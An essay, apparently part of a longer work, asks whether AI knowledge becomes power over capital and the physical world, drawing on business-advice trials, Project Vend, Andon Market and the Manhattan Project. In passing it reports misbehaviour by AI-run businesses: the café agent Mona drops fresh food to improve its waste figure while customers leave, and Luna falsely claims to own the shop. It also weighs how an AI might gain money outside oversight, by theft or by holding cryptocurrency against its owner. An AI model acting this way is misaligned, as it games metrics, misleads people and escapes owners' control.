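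Other connections between fields have been smaller, and people have guided more of the work. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about Steiner trees, the shortest networks connecting a set of points. Google's Gemini identified one step as a map that never increases distances, so it used the Kirszbraun extension theorem, a result about such maps that specialists in algorithms seldom use. The paper reports that models rarely solve a deep open problem in one attempt and usually need someone to correct them along the way.

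*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* separates two ways of connecting fields. In the easier one, both fields already have the necessary parts and someone only has to notice that they fit, while in the other, someone must invent the connecting theory. The unit distance result looks mostly like the easier kind, because Bloom says existing theory could answer the number-theoretic question once someone had phrased it properly. Reading everything helps a great deal with noticing a fit and less with inventing a theory, though a system that reasons well might manage that too.

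Medicine has produced a case much like Swanson's. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, from the research organisation FutureHouse, describes a system that searches papers, proposes treatments and analyses experiments. Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, nobody had linked the drug to that disease before, and laboratory tests confirmed that it helped retinal cells clear debris. The fields were close, since doctors already used drugs of this type elsewhere in the eye. Nature Asia (2026) adds that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

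### What the record leaves out

A system trained on the written record can't learn from it what nobody wrote down. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is unwritten. His examples included a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. These people may have no scientific knowledge that others lack, but they know the particular circumstances of time and place. Hayek was arguing against central planning. He thought no planner could collect all these facts because they are scattered among millions of people and change constantly. Prices let people respond to the facts without collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why.

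An AI can read prices too, but a price doesn't show which steamer has an empty hold. That fact is easy to put into words but worthless after the ship has sailed, so an AI can't learn it from training on last year's text. Someone has to give the AI access to today's bookings.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different gap, between what people know and what they can put into words. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the lean and the inverse square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner from falling off. Industry has the same difficulty. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi recalls that Hungary imported a machine for blowing light bulbs that went a whole year without producing a flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

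In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new device, the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Published papers described the laser, but none of the scientists he studied built a working one from papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, often through visits, and even that didn't guarantee success. Some builders had kept one electrical lead short without realising that its length mattered, so they couldn't have reported it in a paper.

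Collins's study is strong evidence that the record was inadequate at the time, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge could never have been recorded, since anyone can now write down that the lead should be short. Collins later distinguished three kinds of unwritten knowledge: things people merely happen not to have spelled out, bodily skills like the cyclist's, and things people absorb by living in a society, such as how close to stand to a stranger. He doubted that machines would acquire the social kind. The other two look more accessible, because a careful observer can record the unspoken details of a laboratory, and a machine with wheels and sensors can learn to balance by trial and error.

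### Learning beyond the record

Developers can give a model this missing knowledge through use, sensors and private data, but each route has difficulties. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI must now learn by doing. He thinks innovation must therefore wait for adoption, because people have to use a system before it can learn from its mistakes. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Driving is an unfavourable case, though, because a mistake can kill someone, whereas early mistakes in drafting invoices do less harm.

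Private data can take a system beyond what anyone has published. Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a goal, then alternates between analysing the data and searching papers. *Kosmos* (2025) presents seven discoveries in fields ranging from materials science to statistical genetics. Three matched findings in unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that the system hadn't consulted, so it had derived them from the data. Independent scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements in its reports accurate, so anyone who intended to act on a report would still have to identify the inaccurate statements, about a fifth of the total.

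This route depends on permission from the people who hold the data. A hospital or a shipping company may let a model read its files for a particular job without allowing the developer to train on them. Only the copy doing that job would then have the information about the empty hold. Patel's picture of an AI that learns every job in the economy and pools the results therefore requires permission to pool what it learns as well as to do the work. Pooling would also suit skills better than passing facts, since every repair shop could use a better way of reconditioning tractor parts, but not the news that a particular customer is about to close an account.

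### Two trials of business advice in Kenya

If recorded knowledge were what small firms lacked, a cheap AI adviser trained on much of the written record should help them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 640 Kenyan business owners between May and November 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and computer shops.

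The researchers randomly gave some owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. They told it to consider local conditions, so that it would suggest raising money from relatives or a *chama*, an informal cooperative, instead of from venture capitalists. The other owners received a standard business guide. Both groups reported their profits and revenues in four surveys over two months, and the researchers combined these figures into one index.

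| Firms | Effect on the index, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in profits or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | none detectable |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% to −10% |

The weaker firms' loss is about 8 percent in the working paper and nearly 10 percent in the *Management Science* version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The gain for stronger firms is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The difference between the two groups is more certain, at 0.27 standard deviations with an interval from 0.06 to 0.48. The average result doesn't rule out a modest benefit like that of ordinary business training, which raises profits by about 10 percent and costs far more per person.

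The researchers' explanation has changed. In 2024 they thought weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems, such as a shoe shop close to bankruptcy. In the journal version, they report that neither the questions nor the advice seems to explain the gap, and they attribute it to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues write that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out. This is plausible but less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which suggestions owners followed. Money may also have mattered, since many of the suggestions were costly and a struggling shop can less easily afford an expensive mistake.

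GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably give better advice. A better model might close much of the gap, but its advice still wouldn't account for a recent price cut by the wholesaler two streets away unless the owner thought to mention it.

An earlier Kenyan trial suggests how much that sort of fact is worth. In *Mentors or Teachers?* (2018), the economists Wyatt Brooks, Kevin Donovan and Terence Johnson studied women who ran small, fairly new businesses in Dandora, a poor district of Nairobi. They randomly offered some women classroom business training and others regular meetings with a successful businesswoman from the same district, and left a third group alone. The classes changed how women ran their businesses but had no detectable effect on profits. Mentoring raised profits by about 20 percent on average, partly because the mentors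 helped women find cheaper suppliers. The benefit faded as the pairs stopped meeting.

The classes taught bookkeeping and marketing, which business guides cover, while the mentors knew Dandora. Encouragement or the women's greater trust in a neighbour could also explain the mentors' advantage, but the change of suppliers points to local knowledge, and the fading benefit fits Hayek's view that such knowledge goes out of date. Brooks and colleagues' result counts against step 3 as the sceptic states it, because some knowledge was a binding constraint for these women. They could not have got that knowledge by reading, so the result counts equally against expecting a system to gain power over Nairobi's markets just by having read everything.

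### When everyone has the same adviser

Power includes getting one's way against other people, and knowledge helps with that only if one knows more than they do. If two rival shops on the same street consult the same system, each learns how to attract customers but neither gains an edge. A third of the owners in the GPT-4 trial were using ChatGPT at least once a week before it began. Otis and colleagues also foresaw a worry about using the same tool as a competitor, since a tool that learned from one owner's questions could help the other.

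Some knowledge still benefits people when everyone has it. If every town learns how to clean its water, all of them are healthier and none has lost anything. The shared-access argument applies to contests such as elections, wars, lawsuits and fights for market share.

Even in a contest, giving both rivals the same additional knowledge can change their relative strength. Suppose one rival has twice as much of the other inputs in the production function from the previous section (C = 2 against C = 1). With ρ = −1, the richer rival's output is 1.33 times the poorer one's when both have one unit of knowledge, and 1.98 times when both have a hundred. The poorer rival's output soon approaches a limit, and the richer one's limit is twice as high. With ρ = 0.5, the ratio instead falls from 1.46 to 1.08, because knowledge can substitute for the missing inputs. So if the sceptic is right that inputs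 replace one another poorly, an adviser that everyone can consult would strengthen whoever already has capital and authority. The GPT-4 trial loosely fits that pattern, with judgment as the scarce input. The HBS AI Institute similarly concludes that companies will gain an advantage by telling good AI advice from bad and acting on it.

Access to the best models may not be equal. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal to OpenAI, so rivals couldn't use it when the company announced the result. A developer that keeps its best model to itself has a knowledge advantage until its rivals catch up.

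Narayanan and Kapoor use a version of the shared-access argument against the fear that AI will overpower humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people today differ little biologically from people of the distant past, and owe their far greater power to better knowledge, tools and technology, including AI. On this view, it is a mistake to compare an AI with an unaided human, because the AI's opponents would have AI too. Knowledge has a large role in this argument, since it is part of what separates a modern engineer from an equally clever hunter-gatherer, but machines would not be the only ones to have it.

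Even if a person and an AI know the same things, though, the AI may do more with them. It can act on a fact immediately, while a person has to read the AI's advice, understand it and decide what to do. In chess, a human working with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but eventually the engines became so strong that the human added little and slowed them down. Humans may remain useful for longer in slower, less predictable contests, and laws can require a person to approve important decisions. But requiring approval would slow those decisions, and a government or company that feared losing to a faster rival would be tempted to drop the requirement.

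Removing the person who reads an AI's advice also removes what that person knows. In the GPT-4 trial, struggling owners lost by acting on the adviser's suggestions, while stronger owners, who chose differently, seem to have gained. A system that ran the shops itself might have avoided the struggling owners' bad choices, but to match the stronger owners, it would have had to know what they knew about their customers and their street.

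## Capital: can knowledge be turned into money?

A system that ran the shops itself would also need money for stock, rent and wages. Step 4 of the sceptical argument is that knowing more is not a quick way to get what is scarce. Capital is a good first test of this, because money is easy to count and clever people have long tried to make it.

### Thales and the American Question

In the *Politics*, Aristotle describes how the philosopher Thales answered his neighbours in Miletus, who thought his poverty proved that philosophy was useless. One winter Thales worked out from the stars that the next olive harvest would be very large. He spent the little money he had on deposits for all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, which were cheap because nobody bid against him. At harvest time, when everyone suddenly needed a press, he rented them out at whatever price he liked.

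Aristotle thought people told the story about Thales because he was famous for his wisdom, so it is poor evidence that anyone ever got rich from astronomy. But it illustrates how knowledge can become money, and what else that takes. Thales needed some starting capital, and he needed the owners of the presses to honour their agreements. Aristotle adds that the scheme was really a monopoly. If Thales had controlled only one press, his forecast would still have earned him a good rent, but he couldn't have set the price.

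The forecast was worth money only because other people didn't have it. Suppose the right to use a press at harvest will be worth 10 drachmas if the harvest is large and nothing otherwise. If people think the chance of a large harvest is one in five, the right sells for about 2 drachmas, and someone who knows the harvest will be large can buy it and make 8. If everyone knows, the owners charge 10 and the buyers make no profit.

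The economist Deirdre McCloskey has turned the neighbours' complaint into what she calls the American Question, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" She recalls a meeting about a proposed code of ethics for economists, where someone joked that the first rule should be "Never predict interest rates". An economist who knew where interest rates were going could make a fortune by trading. A reviewer of her book for FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, was often asked for such forecasts. He eventually realised that if he had known the answer, he wouldn't have been wasting his time talking to the people who asked.

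The book *If You're So Smart* (1990) applies the same reasoning to experts in general. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011), McCloskey describes the expert as a bookish person who consults what is already known and must therefore settle for low wages. "Smartness of the expert's sort cannot proceed to riches," she writes. This is a serious problem for the idea that an AI could get rich from broad expert knowledge, since an AI trained on the written record also draws on what is already known, and market prices, such as the price of copper, already reflect what textbooks imply about them.

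Knowledge can still make its owner money if nobody else has it, if the owner acts on it first, or if the owner can use it better than other people. An AI might manage any of these. It can read a company's accounts within seconds of publication, and it can combine published findings that nobody has put together, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. But Swanson would have had trouble charging for his discovery, because any chemist's shop could sell fish oil. And once many traders use the same model, prices will soon also reflect whatever it infers from public information.

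Economists disagree about when the American Question is fair. DBx (2021), on the Cafe Hayek blog, thinks it a fair reply to scholars who claim to know enough to advise governments on fine-tuning particular markets. Another economist, David Henderson, considers it inappropriate to ask of academics who claim to have found large profit opportunities. The question works best against forecasts of traded prices, because anyone with a broker can act on such a forecast the same day. It is much weaker against someone who knows how to run a steelworks better but doesn't own one. That person may be poor because they lack capital, or because they prefer teaching, as Thales preferred philosophy.

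### Advice and cash for tailors in Accra

In *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana*, Karlan, Knight and Udry (2014) tested whether advice and cash would raise the profits of 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra. Good advice should help if small businesses are poor because they lack knowledge, and cash should help if they lack capital. Each tailor or seamstress had at most five workers, and only 17 percent kept written financial records.

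The economists hired consultants from Ernst & Young, who visited some of the tailors over a year and spent about ten hours with each. The consultants taught bookkeeping first, then costing, customer service and marketing, and adapted their advice to each shop. Eight months after the consulting began, the economists gave some tailors 200 cedis, about $133, which roughly doubled the cash they had to invest. The table compares monthly profits across all the follow-up surveys.

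| Group | Tailors at the start | Effect on monthly profit, in cedis |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting only | 41 | +0.9 (standard error 21.4) |
| Cash only | 38 | −45 (p < 0.05) |
| Consulting and cash | 36 | −23 (not significant) |
| Neither | 45 | average profit 146 |

The tailors did take the advice. After six months, those with consultants were 45 percentage points more likely to keep records. Those who received only cash put about 179 cedis more than the control group into the kind of investment they had said they wanted to make. But by the final survey, the share of advised tailors who kept records had fallen from 63 percent to 28 percent, and a year after the grants the extra investment had stopped.

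*Hoping to Win, Expected to Lose* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2012) explains this as rational experimenting. In its model, a costlier way of working is profitable only for people with a talent for it, and nobody knows whether they have the talent until they try. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that a tailor has the talent, G the extra monthly profit if she does, and L the monthly loss if she doesn't. Trying for one month changes her expected profit by pG − (1 − p)L. If p is 0.2, G is 50 cedis and L is 30, she can expect to lose 14 cedis. But she can stop after one bad month, and if she has the talent, she can keep earning the extra profit. Over a year she can expect to gain 12 × 10 − 24, or 96 cedis, so trying is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

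Two seamstresses received both cash and advice, but their results differed. "Sarah" began sewing clothes to sell from stock, put her phone number on the labels and hired a second employee, and her monthly profit rose from 90 cedis to 333. "Jess" was caring for her dying mother and never bought the 25-cedi padlock that would have let her leave fabric in the shop overnight. Her profit rose from 30 cedis to 80, a gain less than half the control group's average.

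The model explains the results of the advice better than those of the cash grants. With the numbers above, the group's average profit would be about 10 cedis a month higher than without the experiment once the untalented had given up, and a trial with a standard error of 21 could easily miss that. The trial also can't rule out the modest gain that business training usually brings. But a year after the grants, profits in the two groups that received cash were 75 to 98 cedis below the control group's, which is odd if tailors quickly drop whatever doesn't pay. The 2012 paper also compares the model with 18 other experiments and finds mixed support.

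In the Accra trial, ten hours of good general advice, with or without $133, did not transform these businesses, though the economists had hoped it would. This doesn't show that business knowledge is worthless in Accra, but something else was the binding constraint on profits, perhaps talent or local demand for dresses.

### Case studies for startups

A much larger trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), found that knowledge could bring in money within weeks. It involved 515 fast-growing startups from around the world. Every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* About half the firms, chosen at random, also studied case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others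 attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

The groups were therefore meant to differ only in knowledge and some encouragement to use it. The firms that saw the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. One startup automated tender classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring any technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

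The revenue figure is less solid than the count of uses. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, only about 26 of the roughly 260 treated, so a few big contracts could move the average a good deal. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan the researchers registered before the results were in, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress, and whether each firm was still operating six months after the programme.

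Knowledge paid here and not in Accra, probably in part because the kind of knowledge was different. Bookkeeping is centuries old, and any tailor's competitors can learn it. In autumn 2025 few people knew how to reorganise a whole company around AI, so a founder who learned it early had something rivals lacked, as Thales had. The startups also had the models, credits, training, mentors and often the engineers they needed to act on the cases. They could sell to customers almost anywhere, whereas a seamstress sells mostly to people who can walk to her shop.

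The length of the follow-up may matter as much. Karlan and Udry's team followed the tailors for two years. Five months into the consulting, advised tailors were earning 26 cedis a month less than the control group. Two months later they were earning more, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and after that it disappeared. A ten-week study could have measured only the loss or only the apparent gain. The startups' advantage could also shrink as other firms read the same case studies.

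Unlike the GPT-4 adviser in Kenya, the case studies don't seem to have favoured firms that were already doing well. Thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem* that startups with more customers and funding at the start did not gain more than the others. The big winners emerged during the programme. This fits the Ghanaian model, in which people learn whether they have the talent only by trying.

### Does knowledge replace capital?

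The startups that saw the cases also reported 39.5 percent less demand for outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change. This looks like evidence against step 2 of the sceptical argument, the claim that the inputs replace one another poorly. If a firm that knows where to use AI can grow with much less money, knowledge has replaced some of the capital it would have needed.

According to the registered plan, the researchers measured demand for capital by how much investment founders expected to need, not by how much they spent or raised, which makes the result less dramatic. Founders may expect to need less because their firms operate more cheaply, in which case knowledge has replaced capital. They may also expect to need less because customers have started paying, in which case they have used knowledge to get capital from customers instead of investors. The second explanation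 counts against step 4 but doesn't affect step 2. Both may be true, and the published totals don't separate them.

Every firm in the trial was also using someone else's capital. The models ran in data centres that other companies had built, and the startups had free credits to use them. A small firm can rent computing power by the hour instead of buying machines, but somebody still has to buy them. The 39.5 percent figure describes what a startup needs under those conditions and is weak evidence of how much capital the whole economy needs.

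The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that startups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than their peers, which is consistent with their needing less money. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and the same firms employed 13 percent more engineers and drew heavily on graduates of elite universities, so scarce human talent may have partly made up for the smaller staff.

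### AI systems that run businesses

In both trials, people ran the firms. Since 2025, a few companies have let AI systems run businesses, which tests step 4 more directly. In Project Vend, Anthropic's first attempt, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from the startup Andon Labs filled the fridge.

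Claudius lost money, but seldom because it lacked recorded knowledge. It was good at finding suppliers of obscure goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Any introduction to retailing warns against these mistakes, and a model like Claude could have explained why they are mistakes.

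The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. With newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic described as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped little, since it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Neither AI noticed that a contract they were about to sign for January onions would break a 1958 American law against onion futures, and a staff member had to tell them.

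By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than AI. He told Fortune, in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), that the simpler the operation, the better AI performs. Shops and cafés have been harder for AI to run. On 1 April 2026 his company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna hired two people after telephone interviews, found painters and builders, and chose the stock. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also reports that the shop closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work.

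*KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about as much. Luna was charging $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the street gets plenty of foot traffic. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

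An agent called Mona runs the company's café in Stockholm, which has had similar trouble. Willison (2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. By November, according to the Vietnamese site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona was running on a newer OpenAI model and the café still wasn't profitable. Over the summer, Mona had noticed that pastries were going to waste and had stopped ordering any fresh food. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat except wrapped chocolate balls, and left. The baristas could see them leaving, but Mona's waste figures reflected only the drop in waste.

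The newest results, from December 2026, cover some of the strongest models on the market. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a way to take card payments, a browser and email. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it had spent so little. A site called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503.

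This is weak evidence that the models can't run a business, because few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, and Andon Labs didn't give any people the same task. The rules also forbade contacting strangers to find customers, which is how many new firms get their first orders. Another rule required each business to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. This rule illustrates McCloskey's point, since people won't pay a website for knowledge that a chatbot will give them.

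AI does seem able to make things people want. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked people to design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others on its own. In their first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the human designers'. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of professional designers. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference. But the economists had recruited the buyers and shown them the games. A new business has to find its own customers, and Luna and Mona have mostly failed to do that or have lost the customers who came in.

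### Who owns what an AI earns

In general, only people and organisations can legally own property, sign contracts and sue, and an AI system is neither. Banks have to establish who their customers are, so an account that an AI uses belongs to a person or company. Luna, an AI, operates Andon Market but doesn't own it, although it told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Petersson and his co-founder had to sign the lease themselves, and Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer.

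How much this limits an AI's power depends on whether its owner agrees with it. A hired chief executive can have a great deal of power while spending other people's money, and Luna decided how to spend tens of thousands of dollars without owning any of it. But Andon Labs can cancel the card at any time, and Luna would have no claim to the money. An AI that wanted to keep its funds against its owner's wishes would need a person or company willing to hold them, or money it could control without anyone's permission, such as a cryptocurrency.

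Even a legal owner's wealth depends on the people in charge. Aristotle follows the story of Thales with one about a Sicilian who bought up all the iron from the mines and made a 200 percent profit. Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, let him keep the money but ordered him to leave the city.

Theft is the most direct route from knowledge to capital, because it requires no customers, lease or legal ownership. A system that knew of an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software might take money without persuading anyone. As with Thales's forecast, the knowledge is useful only while others lack it, in this case the bank. Stolen money is also harder to use than earned money, because banks can freeze it and investigators can trace it, and a theft large enough to matter would set powerful people looking for the thief. Anthropic warned in its first report on Project Vend that criminals could use business-running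 models to finance their activities, and that more autonomous AIs might eventually have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

An AI can bring in money for its owner without having any of its own. Anthropic sells access to its models to firms such as Andon Labs, which pay for the models' reasoning as well as their knowledge. Anthropic needed capital, computers and staff before it could earn this revenue. The revenue is evidence that a company with money can use a knowledgeable AI to make more, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI that starts with nothing could earn.

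The American Question applies to AI companies too. If their models could reliably run profitable businesses, they could open thousands of them and keep the profits, yet they mostly rent the models to other firms. One reason may be that an AI company gets paid even when the business using its model loses money, as Anthropic did when it earned about $20,000 from the unprofitable shop Andon Market. Another is that a customer such as a bank already has the clients, licences and records that a model lacks.

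Claude owns none of Anthropic's revenue, so that revenue adds to Claude's power only to the extent that people let Claude decide how to spend it. Claude's share of those decisions is growing in small ways. In December 2025 Claudius had to ask a person to make each purchase, but less than four months later Luna had a corporate credit card.

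## Physical action: hands, machines and time

Luna could buy paint and stock with a credit card, but people had to paint the walls and fill the shelves. A sceptic can therefore accept that knowledge earns money and still expect power over the material world to grow slowly, because hands and machines are scarce and physical work takes time. Two historical cases help test this view, because their records separate the effort of working out what to do from the effort of doing it.

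### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, about 84 percent of this went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the nuclear material, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bomb. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein says the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme.

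An input's share of the budget doesn't show how much an extra unit of it would be worth, though. A repair shop may spend most of its money on wages and still be short of a cheap gasket. The 4 percent was as necessary as the 84 percent, and for a time knowledge was the binding constraint. Until chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, no government could have built a bomb, however many factories it owned. By the time Einstein and Szilard's letter reached Roosevelt in autumn 1939, physicists in several countries knew the basic science, and they lacked mainly the plants and the engineering to run them.

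Ignorance also made the plants more expensive. The project spent $27 million on heavy water factories in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never used heavy water on a large scale during the war. It also built two enormous uranium plants that used different processes, at about $500 million each, partly because nobody could say in advance which would succeed. Both contributed in the end, so better knowledge would not have saved the full cost of either. It would have replaced a little of the capital, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it could have replaced most of it.

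Twenty years later, Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tested how much of an obstacle the design still was. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, it asked two physicists with new doctorates, and later a third, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only published sources. Supervisors communicated with them in writing to avoid giving away answers through their reactions. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists finished after about three person-years of work, and James Frank, a veteran designer who helped oversee them, told them that their weapon would have worked.

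An appendix to the laboratory's report estimated that a typical facility for producing the material would cost a country $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The pay of three junior physicists was trivial by comparison. So once the science was public, the need for design knowledge did little to hold a state back, and the Archive still considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier.

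The experiment is consistent with knowledge being a bigger constraint than the costs suggest. The three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use Livermore's computers. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos had known for certain, and they never had to build anything. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer. A country that bought the plants would still have had to learn to run them, and it might have had the same trouble as the Hungarians with their light-bulb machine. Part of the cost recorded as concrete and steel was therefore the cost of acquiring tacit knowledge.

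Many governments could also have afforded sixty million dollars in the 1960s, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Many of the others went without them mainly because they had allies to protect them, treaties to keep, or enemies who might have attacked the plant, rather than because of the design or the plant itself.

### The vaccine

Clinical Trials Arena reports that Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and the National Institutes of Health had finalised the design of a Covid-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus. The later dates come from Moderna's (2020) announcement of the vaccine's authorisation and from the testimony of the company's president, Stephen Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*.

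| Event | Date | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Design final | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First batch for human trials complete | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 65 |
| Main trial fully enrolled | 22 October | 285 |
| Main result announced | 30 November | 324 |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |
| 45 million doses delivered in the US | 23 February 2021 | 409 |

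Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took less than 1 percent of the time to authorisation, and about 80 percent of that time came after the first trial injection. By day 409, Moderna had delivered only enough doses to give about 22 million people two each, and nearly half a million Americans had died of the disease.

Moderna's scientists could design the vaccine in two days because they had spent years acquiring the knowledge, much of it by physical experiment. The speed is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptic than it looks. The company had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and had already chosen the protein to target. It had made more than 100 batches of similar medicines for human trials in the previous two years, and had raised over $5 billion over the previous ten.

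The trial was slow because researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. They gave the vaccine to half of the 30,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest, and based the main result on 196 cases of Covid-19. An efficacy of 94.1 percent means that about 185 of these cases were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so only about 1.2 percent of the placebo group had caught the disease. Researchers could not have sped up the infections without deliberately exposing volunteers.

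But the trial produced knowledge. The vaccine that regulators authorised in December was the one Moderna had designed in January, and anyone who had known in January that it was safe and effective could have begun vaccinating as soon as there were doses. Nobody knew, and the answer wasn't in existing research. The delay counts as a physical constraint if only a trial can supply that kind of knowledge, and as a shortage of knowledge if a good enough theory of the immune system could supply it instead.

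Later events partly support the second reading. In August 2022 American regulators authorised boosters against new variants without waiting for another efficacy trial. They relied on animal tests and on antibody measurements from people who had received a closely related booster. Knowing what to expect let them shorten the later trials, but that knowledge had come from slow physical work, in the original trials and the hundreds of millions of injections since.

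Money saved time as well. The US government committed $955 million to Moderna's development work and ordered doses in advance, so the company could modify its factories and hire staff before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Production then ran short of capacity to fill vials. Hoge told Congress that Moderna was bringing in another contractor and had studied putting more doses in each vial. If filling is the only limit, going from ten doses to 15 would raise output by up to half with the same machines. This change is a recipe in Romer's sense, like the manual on reconditioning tractor parts. But a vial holds only so much, so further growth needs more filling lines.

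### Designing proteins and testing them

By late 2026 AI could do much of the designing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that specialised biology models used to do. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five targets, some of them involved in cancer or immune disease. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make. An outside laboratory, Onava, tested 322 candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, including 18 for the easiest target and one for the hardest.

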